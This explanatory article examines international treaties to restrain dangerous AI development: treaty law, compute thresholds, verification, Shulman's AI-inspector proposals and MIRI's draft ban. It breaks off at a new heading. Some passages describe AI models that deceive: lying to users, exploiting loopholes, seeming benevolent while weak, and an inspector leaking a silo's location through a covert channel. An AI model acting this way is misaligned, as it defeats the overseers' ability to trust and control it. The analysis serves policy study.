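# Treaties to restrain dangerous AI development: enforcement and the problem of states that do not join

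## What a treaty can and cannot bind a state to do

States that joined a treaty to restrain dangerous AI development would promise one another to limit how, or how far, anyone on their territory may build the most capable AI systems. No such treaty is in force. Researchers have drafted some, mostly out of concern that developers will build superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) before anyone knows how to control it.

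Suppose ten states have the chips, money and engineers to train a dangerous AI system. Nine agree to stop, and keep their word. The tenth declines, carries on, and some years later loses control of what it has built. The nine then face much the same catastrophe as if they had promised nothing. Their restraint probably delayed it, since the tenth state had fewer rivals to hurry it and less foreign research to build on. Many treaties achieve more than this with partial membership. If nine of ten states stop dumping waste into a shared sea, the sea gets a good deal cleaner. With dangerous AI, the outcome may depend on whichever state restrains itself least, and international law gives the other nine no direct way to oblige that state to stop.

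### How a state comes to be bound

The basic rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A state usually consents in two steps. Its representative signs, which signals support and normally leaves the final decision open. Later the state ratifies: it formally confirms its consent, often after a vote in parliament. A state that never signed can join by accession, which the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes as having the same legal effect as ratification. Accession is possible only if the treaty provides for it or all the parties agree to it. (Writers on AI treaties often use the word loosely, for joining by any route.)

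A treaty may not yet bind even the states that have ratified it. It enters into force on the terms in its own text, typically once a set number of states have ratified. In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention puts a lighter duty on signatories, which must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless they have made clear that they do not intend to join.

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty in force binding on its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform the treaty. Treaties bind states, but private companies train many of the leading AI models, so a government that joined would have to pass the necessary laws and police its own laboratories. It could not defend a forbidden project on the grounds that its statutes allowed it.

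Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. An outsider can accept an obligation expressly and in writing, and Article 38 leaves room for a treaty rule to bind outsiders as customary international law. Members cannot lawfully use military force to make an outsider join, since under Article 52 a treaty is void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter.

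But Article 34 limits only what the treaty can require of the outsider. The nine can still make promises to each other about how they will treat it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on this. Its non-proliferation measures fall mainly on states outside the agreement, beginning with export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. Such an embargo imposes no obligation on the tenth state but makes the chips harder for it to get.

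A state can also consent to only part of a treaty. When it joins, it may attach a reservation that excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's purpose. Reservations are reciprocal, so if one party exempts its military AI projects, the other parties get the same exemption in their dealings with it. One such reservation could undo most of what the parties to an AI treaty agreed, so drafters would have good reason to prohibit reservations altogether, though they would probably lose some members by doing so.

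A party may also withdraw on whatever terms the treaty sets. If the treaty sets none, the Vienna Convention presumes that there is no right to leave unless the parties' intentions or the nature of the treaty imply one. A party that leaves under an implied right must give at least twelve months' notice.

### Never joins, joins and cheats, joins and leaves

A restraint treaty can fail because a state never joins, joins and cheats, or joins and leaves. The law treats these three cases very differently, though people often group them all under "enforcement".

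A state that never joins a treaty cannot breach it, so member states need some other justification for any action they take against it.

A state that joins and cheats breaks the law, but the other parties have to detect it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states may spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and potentially billions more on deceiving inspectors. Even if the inspectors catch them, the default remedy in the Vienna Convention is weak. Under Article 60, the other parties can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. If one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them can suspend its own obligations without waiting for the rest. A halt on AI development appears to be a clear example of that sort of treaty, so the standard legal response to cheating would free the other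 states to race as well. The 2025 draft agreement acknowledges that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Parties can write stronger penalties into the treaty, but they have to consent to them in advance.

A state may join a treaty and later leave it without breaking the law. It could spend its years of membership building data centres for permitted work, give notice, and start the forbidden project on the day its obligations lapse. The notice period protects other members only if it is long compared with the breakout time, which is how long the state would need to finish the project if it rushed. In practice, leaving can also involve accusations of cheating. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of Russia, which suspended its participation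 in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, while accusing the Americans of not complying.

### What the treaty would restrain

Most proposals begin with training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's internal parameters by running enormous quantities of data through it. The computation this takes is called training compute and is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Proposals usually target compute for two reasons. First, total training compute is a key determinant of what a model can do, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Second, compute requires specialised chips, which have to be made in a factory, shipped to a buyer and housed in a building that draws a lot of electricity, whereas ideas and software can cross borders in seconds. Governments can control the sale of these chips, license their owners or, as the same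 paper suggests, regulate the hardware itself so that large clusters run past a set limit only with authorisation.

A compute threshold turns this into a rule: above a certain number of FLOP, the treaty applies. The arithmetic is simple. Take 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is roughly the peak rate of an Nvidia H100 in a number format common in training. (Analysts often count other hardware in "H100-equivalents" for this reason.) Run them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the total is

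10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Real runs get less out of their chips than this. It would take 1,000 chips 1,000 days to reach the same total. A threshold on the total covers both projects equally, but inspectors looking for big clusters would find the larger one much more easily.

Compute thresholds also become less effective as training methods improve. If a new method halves the compute needed for the same result, a ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP permits a model that used to require 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. For this reason, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes a regime in which states prohibit training runs above the threshold, restrict research that would weaken it, and monitor chips to detect prohibited training. Each state does this at home and accepts verification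 from abroad.

The research restrictions seem likely to be the hardest of these to accept. The 2025 draft agreement argues that states have experience restricting research on nuclear and chemical weapons, and it would have inspectors verify that researchers avoid forbidden topics. However, research ideas are harder to detect than chips, and much AI research has harmless uses.

A ceiling on training does not restrict models that already exist. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier AI, and a model at the frontier when negotiations open may be ordinary by the time the treaty enters into force. Never training a dangerous model would be far easier than containing it, because once it exists, states would need to monitor what people run on their chips as well as what they train. *The Closing Window* describes two ways of doing this, detecting prohibited workloads or confirming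 that chips run only approved models, and concludes that containment at that point might be prohibitively difficult.

The treaty described so far is a halt, under which no one may train beyond the ceiling. A treaty could instead let development continue but mandate safety measures, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or letting outside evaluators in. States would give up much less under such a treaty, so it ought to be easier to get them to sign. Compliance would be harder to check in one respect. Whether a training run exceeded a number is a fairly crisp question, but deciding whether a laboratory tested its model properly takes judgment and access to the laboratory. The tenth state would also gain less by staying out. It would save some time and money by skipping the tests, whereas under a halt it would be the only state free to train beyond the ceiling.

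The two kinds overlap in practice. For example, the 2025 draft agreement is a halt, but it still permits medium-scale training with approved methods.

### The one binding AI treaty

States have concluded one binding international treaty specifically on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. It opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not to slow AI development. Still, its terms are the best available evidence of what binding commitments governments have been willing to accept on AI.

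The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI requires its parties to take measures on matters such as transparency, accountability, privacy and discrimination, and to assess the risks of AI systems. Parties must apply these general duties to their public authorities. For private companies, they can either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024). A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe regretted this unequal treatment in its opinion on the draft. Article 16 requires each party to assess whether certain *uses* of AI call for a moratorium or ban, but leaves the decision to that party.

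Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and national defence is outside its scope. The explanatory report limits the national security clause to activities that really do relate to national security, keeps ordinary law enforcement inside the convention, and notes that other international law continues to apply. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, therefore overstates a little when it calls the clause a blanket exemption. But the convention names no outside body with the power to overrule a government that invokes the clause.

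Article 3 also excludes research and development on AI systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This less well-known exception probably matters more for restraining development, because a frontier training run is research and development of this kind. The only binding AI treaty therefore does not ordinarily cover the activity a restraint treaty would limit, even when the developer is a private company with no military connection.

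The convention relies on reporting for compliance. Each party must send a report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the parties' representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make non-binding recommendations. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. There are no international inspectors and no sanctions for non-compliance, and any party can leave on roughly three months' notice. The convention allows only one reservation, for federal states whose central government lacks certain powers, but its exceptions are so wide that governments had little need of others.

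In the legal analysis *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova reviewed the available negotiating documents and found that the convention's level of protection fell during the negotiations. Negotiators may have accepted weaker terms to get the United States and the United Kingdom to sign, but this finding alone does not establish that.

The Council of Europe's AI convention has gained few members so far. The Dutch government's treaty record, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 20 states and the European Union as signatories on 23 October 2026. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on the opening day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention enters into force about three months after its fifth ratification, and at least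 three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states. Even if four more governments had ratified in early December 2026, it could not have entered into force before April 2027. The Council of Europe's page lists the EU as a party, but in the strict sense of the Vienna Convention a treaty has no parties until it is in force.

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis the Hungarian news site Portfolio summarised in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) ("Easy to sign, harder to keep"), calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning a binding treaty that for now serves mainly as a signal. Governments gain the reputational benefit when they sign and put off the obligations. Portfolio also attributes the delay to procedure, since ratification takes parliamentary votes, legal reviews and sometimes new legislation. Both explanations could be true. Signing still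 has legal effect, because the interim duty under Article 18 already applies.

China, Russia and India are not among the convention's signatories, and at present they cannot join. Signature is open only to Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member states that helped to negotiate the text, and the three belong to none of these groups. Other states must wait until the convention enters into force, and then need an invitation that every existing party has agreed to (Council of Europe, 2025).

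## Shulman's proposals: AI systems as inspectors and enforcers

Parties to the Council of Europe's convention report on their own compliance. A treaty to restrain dangerous AI development would need better evidence than self-reports, and would need it before a forbidden project finished. Between 2009 and 2011, Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), suggested that AI systems might eventually supply this evidence by acting as inspectors, and might also enforce the rules.

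At the time, several writers wanted regulation to slow progress towards machines as capable as skilled humans, to give developers time to make them safe. Sceptics answered that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such rule, and some pointed to the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discussed where the nuclear comparison fails. In a 2011 extended abstract, Shulman and Stuart Armstrong concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate.

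### What states would gain

The argument depends on an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast progress that begins once AI systems do the work of improving AI. Shulman and Armstrong did not expect AI weapons in themselves to upset the balance of power, because a state whose drones are slightly worse than its rival's can still deter the rival with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But if AI multiplies the pace of research by twenty, a rival that is six months behind is missing ten years of progress at the old pace, and it keeps falling further behind until its own explosion begins. Shulman and Armstrong thought such a gap was much more likely than a one-generation lead in any particular weapon to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

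Gaps of months or years between rivals are historically normal. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Even with extensive espionage, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. With AI, the gap would depend on how quickly the technology spreads. If rivals can copy or steal each new system within weeks, nobody gets a decisive lead and this half of the argument weakens.

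The other half of the argument concerns accidents, and it holds whoever is ahead. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. The episode is therefore poor evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Armstrong argued that developing advanced AI could itself carry a substantial risk. The winner would collect most of the benefit while everyone shared the risk, which gives each competitor a reason to trade safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, turned this into a formal model. Shulman and Armstrong also expected the powers that were most optimistic or cavalier about the danger to be the most likely to take the lead.

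A new nuclear power adds to the threat other states face, but the increase is bearable because deterrence has been stable and the existing nuclear powers protect their allies. By contrast, merely finishing an AI system that could start an intelligence explosion would put every state at risk, either from an accident or from the builder's dominance. On this reasoning, states should want an AI treaty more than they wanted nuclear ones.

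The size of the prize also gives nations a reason to cheat, though. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015), a survey of the field, reports that the economist James Miller made this point at the time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was the usual term for AI at or above human level across a wide range of tasks.) Miller suggested that a nation losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike to stop the winner, even if it expected to lose most of its population in the retaliation. Every nation would prefer to avoid that outcome, but he thought secret development would be so easy that most would break a treaty anyway.

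When the philosopher David Chalmers discussed dangerous AI with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent its development, since that would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) retells this story and raises the concern that explaining the stakes to governments might start an arms race earlier. It tentatively favors open discussion, partly because governments that think about the problem decades ahead have time to negotiate.

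Shulman and Armstrong had in mind an agreement that would avert the race, let development continue under more rigorous safety measures and share the benefits among all the powers. They did not propose a ban, because they thought AI's economic and humanitarian benefits would make it very hard to win support for one without strong evidence of high near-term risk. Their agreement is closer to a treaty that mandates safety measures than to a halt, which makes the inspectors' job harder.

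### Why cheating would be hard to catch and harder to punish

Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large specialised equipment. Shulman and Armstrong wrote that AI research needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware, so verification would mean "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers" throughout every member's territory.

Others were more pessimistic about the same difficulty. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that international institutions could not verify a global ban on AI-driven weapons, and that such a ban would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament. He preferred that governments fund research into safe AGI and leave its development unregulated. Mark Gubrud, who introduced the term AGI, thought that states could solve the problem only by giving up some sovereignty, accepting intrusive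 verification and moving towards an integrated security system, "in effect a single global regime". He also expected automation to make countries more self-reliant and therefore less inclined to cooperate.

The premise these writers shared, that AI development is hard to detect, now holds only in part. Sotala and Yampolskiy already suspected that cutting-edge research would need large investments, which less elaborate surveillance might detect. Training a frontier model now takes so many specialised chips that most current verification proposals begin with them. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman himself remarked that the world has only so many giant server farms and that they are identifiable, though he was explaining why a hostile AI might prefer to hide inside one. But a small team can still do much of the research on more efficient training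 methods without a conspicuous building.

Punishment is the other difficulty. A state that secretly builds a nuclear weapon still has to live with sanctions and with neighbours who rearm, so the prospect of later punishment can deter it. A covert intelligence explosion, Shulman and Armstrong noted, could leave the violator strong enough to withstand any later sanctions. A rough calculation shows how much this demands of the inspectors. Let *G* be what a state expects to gain if its secret project succeeds, *S* what it loses if the others catch it in time, and *d* the probability that they do. If nobody can punish a success, cheating pays on average whenever (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dS*. The treaty therefore deters only if

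*d* > *G* / (*G* + *S*).

If the gain equals the penalty, the inspectors need a better than even chance of catching the project before it finishes, and if the gain is ten times the penalty, they need a chance above 91%. A government that takes the accident risk seriously will estimate a lower gain *G*, perhaps far lower, and much weaker inspection would then deter it. But those who most need deterring presumably do not take the risk seriously.

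Grant Wilson's proposal for an international treaty, from the same period, was possibly the most detailed until then, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy. A body of experts would decide whether AGI or another dangerous line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern". If it had, states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it temporarily. Wilson also proposed ethical oversight bodies for researchers, monitoring of the abuse of dangerous technologies, and oversight of scientific publications, but not machine inspectors.

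An expert body is a sensible answer to a problem raised by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and Joel Pitt. They observed that no clear line separates ordinary AI from AGI and that attempts to draw one had failed. They thought this, together with the obvious economic benefits, made regulation based on speculative long-term risks unlikely. A treaty definition would be fixed, but experts can at least revise their judgement as the technology changes. Wilson's design is less help against a state that hides its work, and it does not bind a state that never joins. Shulman's remedies mostly address concealment.

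### AI that searches surveillance data

Sotala and Yampolskiy credit Shulman's 2009 paper with the idea that narrow AI and early AGI could analyse data from mass surveillance and wiretapping to make sure that nobody was developing more advanced AI. Governments already collect far more data than their analysts can read. An AI system that processed all of it might detect, for example, that a supposedly civilian company had recruited forty specialists and bought unusual amounts of electricity.

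Each state can run its own AI system on its own intelligence, so none has to trust another state's system. This approach also covers states outside the treaty, because espionage does not require the target's consent. These are advantages over any inspection scheme that the parties have to agree on.

People would still have to investigate an AI inspector's alarms, and most of those alarms could be false if forbidden projects are rare. Suppose governments watch a million research groups and computing sites, ten of which are running forbidden projects, and the AI flags 99% of the forbidden projects and wrongly flags one innocent site in a thousand. It would raise about ten true alarms and a thousand false ones. If the suspicious sites are in another country, that country has to let investigators in, or the accuser has to act on a roughly 1% chance of being right. Better systems would make fewer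 errors, but secret projects will still be rare, and the people running them will try to make them look ordinary.

Mass surveillance faces political resistance too, and Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that anyone would build such a network to address AGI risk alone. They cited the philosopher Mark Walker, who argued that people would sabotage a system that violated their privacy excessively and suggested automatically editing private details out of the data. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought his suggestion unworkable because researchers have repeatedly identified individuals in supposedly anonymous datasets. They thought it more likely that governments and companies would build up surveillance for their own reasons and that AI regulators could later use it.

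### Inspectors that can report only violations

An inspector with enough access to verify a treaty also has enough access to spy effectively. Governments therefore limit where foreign inspectors can go, and a cheater can hide violations in the places they can't visit. Shulman's most original proposal was an AI inspector with full access but almost no ability to communicate what it sees.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagined that engineers could copy the workings of a human brain into software closely enough for the software to do a person's job. An organisation could then test one such emulation exhaustively for loyalty, save it, and run any number of identical copies. Shulman expected competition to favour groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, which he called superorganisms. He then considered two mutually distrustful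 states, each with a government staffed by copies from its own superorganism. He thought a treaty between them to restrict dangerous technology would fail without some means of inspection and enforcement.

Shulman's design starts with joint teams of AI systems, to which each state contributes copies from its own lineage. Each team runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering, and all its members can examine the incoming sensory feeds. Each member has an independent way to alert the outside world to a violation, so no state's copies can suppress an alarm. Outgoing messages are public, and short enough to leave little room for hidden codes. The operators regularly restore the team to an earlier saved state, which erases what it has learned. A country could then let the monitors roam its territory without fearing that their knowledge would help an enemy attack it, except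 as punishment for a violation.

The restriction on messages has to be very tight. Even an inspector that may send only one word a week, "violation" or "none", could in principle give away the position of a missile silo in 36 weeks if it were disloyal, because 36 yes-or-no answers are enough to locate a site on the earth's surface to within about 100 metres. Resetting its memory would not prevent this if it could still see the silo and the date, since it could work out each week which answer to send next. The country is protected in this case because the messages are public. To send the position, the inspector would have to raise many false alarms, and the host state could show that they were false. A channel that allowed a sentence or two of free text would be much harder to police, because an inspector could hide a code in its choice of words without raising any false alarm.

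Shulman gave his inspectors human origins, but he seems to have meant the argument to apply more widely. The Oxford Martin School's notice *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), for a talk he gave that January, describes the same pressures acting on intelligent programs in general. Sotala and Yampolskiy likewise describe the proposal as using "machine intelligences" as trustworthy inspectors.

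### Whether anyone could trust the inspector

Whoever builds an AI inspector could make it lie. Shulman's joint teams are a good answer to this problem as long as the distrust is between states. Each state has its own AI copies on the team, and any copy can raise the alarm alone, so the United States does not have to trust a Chinese inspector, and China does not have to trust an American one. Both states need to trust only the shared program that houses the team, and they can read its code.

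The joint team helps much less if the parties distrust the machines themselves. An emulation of a loyal official inherits that official's character, and its copies are identical, so its owners can learn about all of them by testing one. Today's AI models are not copied from a person. Developers train them, and their behaviour can differ from what the developers intended. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out in 2011 that many AI systems could appear benevolent while they were weak and under test, then cause great harm when they became more powerful. If this is true of the AI that the treaty is meant to prevent, it may also be true of the AI that the parties choose as an inspector.

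In the 2023 interview, Patel asked Shulman whether AI progress might itself offer a way to verify other parties' intentions or capabilities. Shulman replied that it could in a number of ways, but that in the scenario they were discussing, hostile goals had already subverted all the world's AIs. Two rival governments with separately built inspectors would still have a problem if both inspectors wanted the dangerous project to go ahead. Shulman's 2010 design protects against a disloyal minority on the team and assumes that each side's own members are sound.

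This makes the proposal look circular, since the parties need trustworthy AI to run the treaty, and the treaty is supposed to give them time to learn how to make AI trustworthy. Sotala and Yampolskiy raise a similar objection to schemes for integrating AGIs into society under strong enforcement. They argue that people would first have to know how to build AGIs that keep to human values, because humans and narrow AI alone could not control powerful AGIs.

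This circularity is a much stronger objection to machine supervision of continued development than to machine supervision of a halt. Under a halt, no one is supposed to have a powerful system, so the inspector only needs to be able to recognise a forbidden training run. A fairly modest program could do that, possibly one simple enough for both sides to check, and humans could confirm its alarms. Under a treaty that lets development continue with safety rules, which Shulman and Armstrong favoured, the inspectors would have to judge systems that get more capable every year, and would need to keep pace with them. The inspectors might well have the same fault that the treaty exists to catch.

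In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shulman discussed a more ordinary version of the trust problem, in which a government asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets an answer very favourable to OpenAI. He thought society might need a lot of work on ways to verify and test claims that AI advice is honest. But he also said that AI has the potential to be more transparent than people, so that parties could verify to one another that a system works in a particular way. The inspector proposal depends heavily on whether it is technically possible for foreign inspectors to examine the inside of a large neural network in a useful way.

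### Machines that enforce the rules

Shulman treated inspection and enforcement as one activity. In the 2010 paper, he wrote that the same ability to make reliable copies could staff a military, bureaucracy and police force. Fresh copies would replace the officers after a short period of work, so they would never drift from their instructions. He imagined as many as one monitor for every resident. Such a force could prohibit weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal democratic constitution, but he acknowledged that it could also create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

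Shulman's scheme is attractive for a treaty because enforcement would no longer depend on a new political decision each time. The Vienna Convention's default remedy only frees the other parties to race. Under Shulman's scheme, the threat of punishment would be credible because the monitors would already be inside the violator's territory, and the violator would have agreed beforehand that the other parties might use the monitors' information to punish it. But signing would be a serious risk for a government, because a false alarm or a dispute about the treaty's meaning would expose its defences to its rivals. Shulman also expected that scaling up the scheme could merge the member states into a "singleton", a system of global governance able to control the competition beneath it. Many governments would see that as a reason to refuse.

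Treaty-following AI is a more modest proposal. States would agree to use AI agents that refuse any instruction that would breach a treaty the state has joined. No foreign machine would need to enter the country, and a government that relied on such agents for programming and research would have trouble staffing a secret project. But it would be hard to show which agents a government actually uses. A state that meant to cheat would keep other agents without the restriction, so inspectors would still have to look for them. The parties would also need to agree on who interprets an ambiguous clause when an agent refuses an order that its own government insists is lawful.

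Both schemes work only on states that accept them. A state that did not join would not admit the monitors and would have no reason to make its own AI systems follow the treaty.

### A leading power that goes slowly

Shulman and Armstrong's last suggestion does address states that do not join, because it does not require their consent. Early AI systems might give some power a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe. That power could then use them to enforce safety regulations on everyone, which would provide "a chance to 'go slow' on subsequent steps". This arrangement would not be a treaty in the usual sense.

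If it worked, the leader would no longer have to trade safety for speed, because it would have no competitors left, and the rest of the world would be safe from the least restrained state. But their own argument gives several reasons for doubt.

The leader gets its advantage by racing. If states that are careless about safety are more likely to take the lead, the state that ends up enforcing the safety rules is likely to be one that took them lightly. It might change its behaviour once the pressure was off, but no other state could force it to. It would also have to get through the early stage, when haste does the most damage, without an accident.

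The period before the lead becomes decisive is also dangerous. Rivals that see a decisive lead coming know they will soon be unable to resist, so Miller's first strike is most tempting then. The leader's promise to enforce only safety rules is hard to believe when nothing will bind it afterwards. Shulman and Armstrong observed that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could have permanent consequences, possibly including permanent totalitarianism, if its owner used it to entrench its position. A binding agreement before the race is won, covering what the winner may do and how it will share the benefits, would reduce both fears, but it would need the kind of verification that this remedy is supposed to replace.

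Later writers have looked for a less dangerous enforcer. Goertzel proposed an "AGI Nanny", a powerful system that would watch over the world and hold back more dangerous AI. The later paper *Narrow AI Nanny* rejects that version because the Nanny would itself be superintelligent and not easy to control. It instead proposes that the intelligence services of a nuclear superpower use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage, then to run a global surveillance system that stops anyone from building unauthorised AGI. Limiting the AI makes the circularity less severe but doesn't settle who gave the superpower this authority.

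### What Shulman kept and what he changed

In interviews in 2023 and 2024, Shulman repeated much of his earlier argument and applied it to present-day AI. He told Patel that the United States, the European Union, Russia and China all have an interest in AI that does not destroy civilisation, and that they would need to give each other credible assurances about racing. He still thought that a lead could allow caution, because a country a year or two ahead can put off building the robot armies that might one day overthrow it, while closely matched countries are more likely to take the risk.

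In 2023 Shulman described a common regulatory regime for the United States and allied countries that does not involve brain emulations. Companies would need a government safety inspection before deploying a training run larger than earlier ones by more than a certain amount. Treaty drafters now favour compute rules of this kind. Shulman warned that the regime could still fail if governments cited the threat of foreign competition to justify lowering the standard.

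In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman opposed voluntary pauses by AI companies but saw a stronger case for binding international controls close to "crunch time", the point at which AI can automate the work of improving AI, and at which AI takeover and threats to nuclear deterrence become realistic. He argued that having two years instead of two months for safety work would make an enormous difference then, and that clear evidence of what AI could do would create far more political will. He warned that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, might use up the willingness to stop that governments and companies would need later.

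This is plausible, but it leaves very little time for diplomacy. Goertzel and Pitt thought that regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that would make AGI's feasibility obvious to the public and to governments. Full AGI might then arrive, they thought, before anyone could negotiate an arms control treaty. Even the Council of Europe's far less demanding convention is still not in force.

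States might reconcile the two by negotiating the treaty early but leaving its strictest obligations inactive at first. Wilson's expert body could decide when to activate them, since under his proposal the duty to restrict research begins only when the experts find that concern is warranted. In the meantime, the parties could build and test the inspection system while the AI systems they used for it were still weak enough to check.

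## A ban led by the United States and China that contains outsiders

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a ban on advanced AI in a fifteen-article draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would stop developing more capable AI, bring in as many other countries as they could, and try to keep the rest from getting the means to develop it. Shulman, who used to work at MIRI, and Armstrong did not propose a ban in 2011 because they thought AI's benefits would make it very hard to win support for one.

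The website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a similar draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The two texts share most of their wording and all their main limits, but they distribute power among states quite differently.

### The case for a halt

Modern AI models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and no one can read these parameters to explain why a model made a particular choice, or edit them to give it a particular goal. The MIRI team points out that current models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. The team expects much harder problems with systems that can outthink their overseers, when a single failure might be impossible to recover from. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods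 would kill everyone.

The MIRI team argues that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt, because governments already impose strict rules on the nuclear industry and others to prevent far less likely and far smaller disasters. In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The team also hopes that governments with other worries, such as mass unemployment or the loss of nuclear deterrence, would support a halt.

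If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the winner of the race gains nothing, whereas Shulman and Armstrong assumed that the winner would collect most of the benefit while everyone shared the risk. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people who expect a country to defect are picturing leaders who think superintelligence has a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They accept that some state might gamble on those odds, but they think the real odds are far worse and that a leader who understood this would want the treaty as much as anyone.

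This argument is much weaker for a leader who believes the 10% figure. That leader might still gamble, especially if they expected a rival to do so anyway. The draft therefore needs its penalties and inducements even if every government takes the danger fairly seriously.

The team wants to stop now because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. In a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, one of the four who wrote the draft, compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog (Scher 2025).

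The team also argues that no country can do this alone. It estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Some later advocates want a narrower ban. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued that slowing down does nothing about the eventual danger (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). ControlAI's draft bill for the US Congress would prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI development alone. This is easier to defend politically, but somebody would have to decide at what point an AI counts as superintelligent. The MIRI team does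 not think anyone can do that in advance, so its draft prohibits all training above a fixed size.

### Who decides

An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would set policy for MIRI's coalition and pay its regular budget. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and keep the technical rules current. Its head could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

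The Council acts only by consensus, so a challenge inspection, meaning a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the agreement of both the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the agreement. To compensate, the draft has each superpower run its own verification with its own intelligence services, and gives both of them everything the technical body learns. But if American intelligence found a hidden Chinese project, the two governments would have to settle the matter outside the Council's procedures.

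Other members would have far less say. Amendments would bind them as soon as the Council agreed. If France joined, a French laboratory planning a medium-sized training run would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. The team argues that no agreement can work without these two countries, and that having few decision-makers lets the rules change as fast as the technology does. Other powerful states could still negotiate for seats.

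The version by Yudkowsky and Soares creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other ten seats rotate among elected states. A majority can order a challenge inspection, so no government can protect its own sites with a veto. Every party must accept an amendment before it binds anyone. This version is fairer to smaller states and closes the inspection gap, but the two countries with the most to give up would have to accept being outvoted about their own data centres.

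### What the parties may not do

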